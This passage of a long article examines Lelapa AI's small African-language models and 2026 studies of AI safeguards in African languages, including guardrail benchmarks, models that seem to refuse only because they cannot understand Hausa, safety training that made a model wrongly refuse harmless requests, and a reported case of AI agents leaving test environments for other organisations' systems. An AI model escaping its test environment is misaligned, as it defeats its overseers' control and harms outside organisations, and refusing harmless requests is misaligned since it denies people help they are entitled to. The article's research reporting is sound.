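She is less right about computing power, at least for adapting a model. The team used up to 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips at once. The usual rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter (a number the model learns in training) for each token. By that estimate, the final run for the 14-billion-parameter model needed roughly 1,800 chip-hours, or about $5,000 at $3 an hour. Earlier experiments would have cost far more, and serving the model to the public costs money every day, but a modest grant could cover the training.

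It is also hard to say who built the resulting model. Adelani's team in Canada adapted a Chinese company's model, using cloud credits from Microsoft and translations from an OpenAI model.

### Lelapa's little models

Lelapa gets around the cost of computing by building small models for narrow jobs. For a call centre, Moiloa would use one model to work out what the customer wants, another to pick out names and similar details, and a third to search for the relevant information. The result would then be matched to a response. She says this costs much less than a large model and avoids invented answers, but it will struggle with questions that nobody planned for.

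In 2024 she said Lelapa had used 150 hours of recordings for its speech transcription model instead of the usual hundreds of thousands. By her figures, the model was about a fifth the size of OpenAI's Whisper, and the company had cut the word error rate (transcription mistakes per word of speech) by an average of 14%.

She didn't say whether she meant percentage points. If Whisper made 50 errors per 100 words, Lelapa's model would make 36 if she did and 43 if she didn't, and neither is good enough for a medical record. Whisper is also a weak baseline for some of these languages, because OpenAI never listed isiZulu or Sesotho as supported. Lelapa has since claimed savings of 60% or 70% in data and computing. It must be using a different comparison for those figures, since 150 hours is over 99% less than hundreds of thousands of hours. Lelapa AI's *The Team Building the Future of Resource-Efficient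 AI* promises to use less data and computing but gives no percentages.

InkubaLM is a small language model that Lelapa trained with computing support from Microsoft. Outside researchers, Lombard and colleagues, compared it with their own MzansiLM, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and AfroXLMR-large, which Jesujoba Alabi and colleagues adapted from an older Meta model. The table shows scores out of 100, with MzansiLM's best result for each task.

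| Task | MzansiLM (0.125 billion parameters) | InkubaLM (0.4 billion) | AfroXLMR-large (0.55 billion) | Llama 3.1 (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting isiXhosa news by topic | 78.5 | 7.4 | 97.3 | 68.4 |
| Finding names in isiXhosa text | 48.4 | 0.1 | 89.9 | 8.2 |
| Identifying what an isiZulu speaker wants | 0.9 | 0.3 | 97.7 | 35.2 |
| General knowledge in isiZulu (guessing gives 25) | 24.7 | 23.4 | – | 40.4 |

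AfroXLMR-large's results support Moiloa's approach. With less than 1% of Llama's parameters, it nearly always identifies what an isiZulu speaker wants, which is what a call centre needs. MzansiLM also did well at turning structured facts into isiXhosa sentences, with a BLEU score of 20.65, against 8.9 for Aya, a model from the Canadian company Cohere that is about 100 times larger.

But the small models that did well had been trained on examples of the task, while Llama had only a prompt. Much of their advantage therefore comes from a few thousand labelled examples, which Meta could also buy. And on tasks that need broad knowledge, MzansiLM does no better than guessing.

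InkubaLM's results are poor. Even without training on the news task, MzansiLM scored 39.1 on it, five times InkubaLM's score. On AfriXNLI, a test of natural language inference, InkubaLM scored about 34% in isiZulu, where guessing gives 33%. Yet Lelapa's Nhlawulo Shikwambane writes in *The AI Industry Has a Compute Problem* (2026) that InkubaLM performs strongly on several tasks, including natural language inference.

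More than 490 people from 61 countries entered a competition to shrink InkubaLM. In *Africa's First Multilingual Small Language Model (SLM) Gets Even Smaller* (2025), Shikwambane reports that entrants cut the model's size by up to 75% without losing performance, and that all five finalists were African. The result reflects well on African engineers, but less so on the model, which already performed poorly on some tests. Lelapa describes InkubaLM as a starting point for developers rather than a finished product.

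### When Africa-centred models do worse

One result seems to count heavily against Moiloa. In *AFRILANGTUTOR*, Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026) asked models to tutor English speakers in ten African languages and used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to grade the answers. Google's Gemma 3 12B scored 59.9. The version Yu and colleagues had adapted for African languages scored 32.3, below even a Llama model with one billion parameters.

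Belay and colleagues suggest two reasons. The adapted models had trained partly on code, maths and synthetic text, and the tutoring took place in English, not in the African languages they had specialised in. A simpler reason is probably that the adapted models lacked instruction tuning, a last round of training that developers usually give a model to teach it to answer requests instead of continuing a text. Belay and colleagues describe every model in their comparison as instruction-tuned, but Yu and colleagues write that they released theirs without this step. If the tutoring test used those releases, it compared them with models that had been trained to answer requests.

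The adapted Gemma scored 58.8 on Yu and colleagues' African-language tests, compared with 54.8 for the original, so the tutoring result is weak evidence against specialising in African languages. The tutoring result does show that a model can improve in isiZulu and still be useless as a product, and big companies are good at finishing products.

Those companies are also adding languages themselves. ITWeb Africa reports that Google has brought Yoruba and Hausa to its AI search features, and in February 2026 the company released WAXAL, an open dataset in 21 African languages. Cohere worked with HausaNLP, a research community, to bring African data into Aya. This work seems to conflict with the idea that outsiders can't do the job, although some of it is what Moiloa asked for. African Next Voices, the speech collection that the Gates Foundation paid for, is a clearer case of building with Africans.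 Vukosi Marivate, a co-founder of Lelapa, worked on it at the University of Pretoria.

Some African companies work on a larger scale. Intron, a Nigerian start-up, trained its Sahara v2 speech model on over 14 million audio clips from more than 40,000 speakers in 30 African countries. The model covers 23 African languages, more than Lelapa's product does.

### Who owns the recordings?

If Google's isiZulu became flawless, a caller in Soweto would be better off and benchmark scores would rise. But the bank's fees would go to California, Google could raise its prices or drop the language, and the people who supplied the recordings would have no say. Abbott compares this to mining, in which foreign companies take raw minerals out of Africa, refine them elsewhere and sell the products back.

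Lelapa's alternative is the Esethu Framework, a set of rules for creating and licensing language data. In *The Future of AI Is Resource-Efficient and We're Building It* (2026), Shikwambane explains that organisations using the data must contribute to future datasets. The first dataset under these rules is ViXSD, a collection of isiXhosa speech from different regions and dialects. If new recordings cost about as much as those in African Next Voices, a $24,000 licence fee would fund another 100 hours. The framework depends on companies choosing to pay, and Google's free data in 21 languages gives them less reason to.

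African ownership isn't the same as community ownership. Lelapa's investors have a claim on its profits, but the speakers in its recordings don't automatically get one. Charging for data could also hurt other African builders. Anri Lombard, the Namibian master's student who led the work on MzansiLM, and his colleagues built their training text from eight public collections, including one from Lelapa. A licence that makes Google pay would have to let students like them use the data for free.

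## Does exclusion make AI less safe and less reliable?

Moiloa's interest in who controls African data fits her view that AI's dangers come from people. In the 2023 talk where she called worrying about sentient machines a privilege, she said she wasn't afraid of AI taking over the world because present harms scared her more. She was glad others were thinking about the long-term risk, but had little patience for it herself.

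### Two kinds of maliciousness

Moiloa divided some of these harms by intent. She used "unintentional maliciousness" to mean bias that gets into a system because its makers didn't build it for everyone who has to use it. One example was software that watches students by webcam during online exams and reports suspected cheating. She said it worked badly on darker skin and accused innocent people. The transcript garbles the product's name, but she probably meant Proctorio. In 2021 the researcher Lucy Satheesan tested the face-detection software that Proctorio appeared to use, and it missed black faces more than half the time.

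Moiloa also mentioned mortgage models that predict more defaults among people of colour, who then pay more. This example is less clear-cut, because if past discrimination has left a group with lower incomes, the prediction may be accurate and still prolong the injustice. Evidence that the model itself is biased would be, for instance, that people of colour default less often than white people with the same score, but she gave no such figures.

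"Intentional maliciousness" covers systems that people build to undermine the rights of others. Moiloa listed surveillance, collecting people's data to exploit them, apps that "undress" women in photographs, and political manipulation.

In both cases she holds people responsible. She said AI "has no will" and "no intent", so blaming it excuses the people and institutions behind it.

She still held most of this view in March 2026. She told Sulaiman that machines still have no will, and that any damage they do comes from their design, whether or not anyone meant it. But she said she had been "one of those ethics people" early in her career. Developers had since become more careful about bias, she said, and the remaining harms were "more subtle". She also worried that only a rich elite would be able to afford AI, or that monopolies would capture it.

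### Does AI need a will to be dangerous?

Moiloa is right that a bank can't blame its software for an unfair loan decision, but who is responsible is a separate question from what could go wrong. A chess program has no will in the ordinary sense, yet it beats its programmers with moves they didn't foresee. People who worry about loss of control expect something similar from far more capable systems, which might pursue a goal in ways their developers never intended and can't stop. Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and entered other organisations' systems. The existence of biased exam software doesn't reduce the chance that this kind of problem will get worse.

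Her ranking is easier to defend as a choice about her own work, because the present harms are certain and she is in a good position to reduce some of them. But the two concerns overlap. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and most of this training is in English. If it doesn't carry over to Hausa or isiZulu, excluding those languages is also a safety problem.

Four studies from 2026 help answer whether it carries over. None comes from Lelapa, but many of the researchers on two of them belong to Masakhane, which Lelapa's technical chief co-founded. The studies support a narrower claim than Moiloa's, that safeguards often work less well in African languages. They don't compare this problem with loss of control or show that African companies build safer models.

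### Which languages can researchers test?

*African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) assesses which languages researchers should include in safety tests. It considers the amount of text online, the quality of machine translation, the number of speakers, and whether a country where the language is spoken has a national AI policy. It rates 15 languages (including Hausa, isiZulu and Swahili) "fully ready", 10 "mostly ready" and 33 "emerging". Nearly all the others, well over 1,900 languages, need more basic work first.

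In the report, "ready" means ready for testing, not safe to use. It rates both Northern and Southern Sotho as fully ready, yet also lists Sotho among the languages in which GPT-4o often failed to reply or switched to English. The policy criterion is weak too, since a government strategy doesn't change how a model answers. Only 12 of Africa's 54 countries had such a strategy.

### Can models recognise a harmful request?

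*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models in ten languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu. xAI's Grok 3 wrote scenarios set in particular countries, such as fraudsters posing as a refugee charity in the Congolese city of Goma, with two harmless and two harmful requests for each. Google Translate produced the African-language versions, and native speakers checked them. The test has about 1,000 requests per language.

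The study measures success with the F1 score, which penalises both missed harm and false alarms, so a model can't score well by flagging everything or almost nothing. Suppose 100 requests are harmful and a model flags 80, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 75% (60 of the 80 flagged) and its recall is 60% (60 of the 100 harmful). F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, which gives 67%.

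The researchers first asked models to label each request safe or unsafe. Some were guardrail models, separate models that check requests or answers for harmful content. Nearly half of the guardrail models scored 53.1% or less in the African languages. Random guessing would score around 50%, because about half the requests are harmful. General-purpose models from the big companies mostly did well. The best open model, which has nine billion parameters and was adapted for African languages, scored 90.6%.

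In the study's summary, models score below 60% on understanding "appropriate safety behavior". That figure comes from a harder task, in which models had to identify which of ten kinds of harm a request involved. Some of these categories overlap. For example, "ethical and moral risk", on which no model scored above 17%, includes deception and manipulation, which are easy to confuse with fraud. A model can therefore put a scam in the wrong category while still identifying it as harmful.

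*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models a different task. Each model read a list of rules and a conversation, then judged whether the assistant in the conversation had broken the rules. AI models wrote the rules and conversations, starting from questions by 155 African experts, including doctors, teachers and lawyers. The ten languages include Ewe, Luganda and isiXhosa. The table shows F1 scores for five of the models, two general-purpose and three guardrails.

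| Model (parameters) | All in English | English rules, African-language conversation | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 (671 billion) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, guardrail (20 billion) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, guardrail (120 billion) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama Guard 3, guardrail (8 billion) | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |

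All five do worse outside English. But 11 of the 15 models did better when the rules were in English than when they were also in an African language. A bank checking its isiZulu chatbot could therefore often get better results by leaving its rules in English.

Bad translation probably explains some of the drop. Google Translate produced the African-language versions, and an automatic quality check rejected three quarters of the Igbo ones. Native speakers checked only 20 examples in each of four languages.

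### Do they respond safely?

Spotting a harmful request is only useful if the model then handles it properly. AFRIGUARD also tested how well models handle these requests, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to grade their answers out of 100.

| Model | Safety, English | Safety, African languages | Language quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 69.0 |
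| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 46.8 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 77.4 | 55.1 | 46.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 8.4 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the top scorer, loses two points outside English, while Llama loses 44. The grader comes from the same model family as Luna, which may have helped Luna's score. But human reviewers agreed with at least 87% of the grader's labels in each of the three languages they checked, so the broad pattern is probably right.

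This fits poorly with Moiloa's argument, because the safest model in African languages comes from one of the companies she calls the wrong builders, and AfriqueQwen, a model adapted specifically for African languages, scores far lower. But her concern about who gets left out still applies, because a clinic that can only afford to run a small open model gets much weaker safeguards than an OpenAI customer.

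### When failing to understand looks like safety

Some models also avoid causing harm simply because they can't write a usable answer. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues found an extreme case in Hausa (*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, 2026). They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, 500 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones, and had Google's Gemini grade the answers.

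The model had a refusal rate of 100%, a perfect score on the usual measure. But Gemini rated 96.2% of those refusals (481) as low quality and only 0.4% (two) as high quality. Many weren't really refusals. When the researchers asked how to steal candles from a particular shop, the model produced a muddled description of the shop, which the grader counted as safe because it contained nothing harmful.

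A model with good judgement would refuse the harmful requests and help with the harmless ones, but this one was little use for either. Asked in Hausa what *dahu* is (a food made from millet), it answered almost entirely in Chinese. Lemofouet and colleagues say that it was unhelpful 74.4% of the time, but they gave half a point for a partly helpful answer, so this figure is the share of available points that it lost. By that scoring, it gave no useful answer to between 49% and 74% of the harmless requests.

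A refusal rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a model is careful or barely knows the language. Azime and colleagues found the same pattern across their ten languages and call it "incidental non-assistance". This kind of safety isn't worth keeping, because the model also fails to help a farmer with a harmless question, and the safety is likely to disappear as the model's Hausa improves. Anyone who teaches a model better Hausa, including Lelapa, should also teach it when to refuse in Hausa.

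Teaching the model to refuse harmful requests clearly in Hausa, without also refusing harmless ones, proved hard. Lemofouet and colleagues trained it on 10,000 Hausa examples of good answers to harmful requests. The share of its refusals that Gemini rated medium or high quality rose from under 4% to 45%, but the model also wrongly refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. A second round of training, which taught it to prefer better answers to worse ones, cut wrongful refusals to 11% but made nearly all its refusals garbled again. These results come from one small model from 2024, so they are weak evidence about the leading models.

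### Small models as guards

Moiloa's preference for small, single-purpose models has stronger support in the case of guardrails. Azime and colleagues trained a guardrail with 270 million parameters, starting from AfroXLMR, the model family that sorted isiZulu requests well in the comparison with Lelapa's InkubaLM. They report that it rivals models up to 30 times larger.

The researchers chose ShieldGemma 9B for the detailed comparison, but matching it is a low bar because this Google guardrail averaged only 53.1% on telling safe from unsafe requests in the African languages. They also trained the small model on data they had made in the same way as the test, which gave it an advantage. Still, the small model is cheap to run, and a clinic could put it in front of a larger model whose own safeguards are weak in Twi or Wolof.

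Extra training can also improve the model that writes the answers. Tiny Aya Earth, a small open model from Cohere, scored 50.3 on safety in the African languages. It scored 68.7 after one pass through about 46,000 examples on a single GPU. A small version of AfriqueQwen rose from 50.5 to 73.9 when it trained on plain requests and answers, but fell to 38.5 when each example also stated whether the request was safe and what type of harm it involved.

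### Does selected data mean fewer false answers?

Moiloa also worries about models that make things up. *Pelonomi Moiloa On AI, Data, And Africa's Next Leap* (iAfrikan, 2025) reported her warning against blind faith in what GPT models produce. She told Sulaiman, without giving measurements, that Lelapa's models are less likely to invent things because the company guides what they learn by choosing their data carefully. She compared this with raising a child in a protected home instead of letting it learn its vocabulary in the street.

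The problem is real in languages with little data. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) examined translations into English by large language models and found that invented text was common for Dinka, spoken mainly in South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad. Translations of medical conversations were especially bad, and in many cases the models invented the whole set, so a doctor could read a fluent English sentence unrelated to what the patient said.

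Whether her solution works depends on what the small model does. In the call-centre design she describes, the system matches each caller to a response. If people have written those responses in advance, the system can't make up an answer, however small the models are, but it can still pick the wrong one. Even at the 97.7% accuracy that AfroXLMR-large reached on isiZulu requests, about one caller in 43 would get the wrong response.

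Models that write their own answers seem to hallucinate more when they are small. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 11 open models in 30 languages and estimated how much of each answer was false or unsupported. The averages ranged from 7% to 12%, and models with up to three billion parameters had significantly higher rates than those with seven to nine billion. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) also found by far the most hallucination in the smallest model it tested, though only in European languages.

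Ul Islam and colleagues found that models that officially support more languages hallucinated more, and that the difference between small and large models grew with the number of languages. This supports Moiloa's argument, since small models that cover only a few languages, like Lelapa's, might avoid some of the problem. But the study compared only a handful of model families, which differed in many other ways.

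Adapting a model to African languages doesn't reliably make it more truthful either. *Uhura* (Bayes, Azime and colleagues, 2024) translated a test of common misconceptions into six African languages. AfroLlama, an eight-billion-parameter model adapted for several of them, scored 24.2%, while Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size scored 32.3%. OpenAI's o1-preview, a leading model at the time, scored 69.3%, down from 82.5% in English. The adaptation did help with school science questions in isiZulu, where AfroLlama scored 40.9% and Llama 26.8%.

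None of these studies tested Lelapa's models or isolated the effect of choosing data carefully. A fair test would be to train two models of the same size, one on carefully chosen text and the other on the same amount of web text, and count each model's false answers.

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test on African facts. It has 100 questions about official statistics, such as Nigeria's fertility rate, each asked in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. GPT-5.6 answered 22% to 31% correctly, depending on the language. N-ATLaS, an eight-billion-parameter model that the Nigerian government helped develop for the country's languages, answered 6% to 15% correctly. But across the four Nigerian languages, N-ATLaS averaged 9.2%, compared with 6.2% for Mistral Large 3, a French model more than 80 times its size. The test counts refusals as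 wrong answers, so it is a better measure of what the models don't know than of how often they make things up.

Even in English, the eight models averaged only 20% on questions about Nigeria, compared with about 50% on the same questions about Britain and the United States. Letting them answer in English when the question was in a Nigerian language changed the average by less than two points, so language wasn't the main difficulty. Afolabi and colleagues suspect the facts are missing because they are in tables in PDF reports, while models learn mostly from ordinary prose.

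This suggests that a version of Moiloa's idea could work if the model can look up facts. N-ATLaS had plenty of carefully prepared examples in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, but good language data doesn't teach a model the fertility rate. Access to the official figures would probably fix that. A single government survey report contains the answers to 81 of the 100 Nigerian questions, so a small model that could search it might well beat GPT-5.6 on this test.
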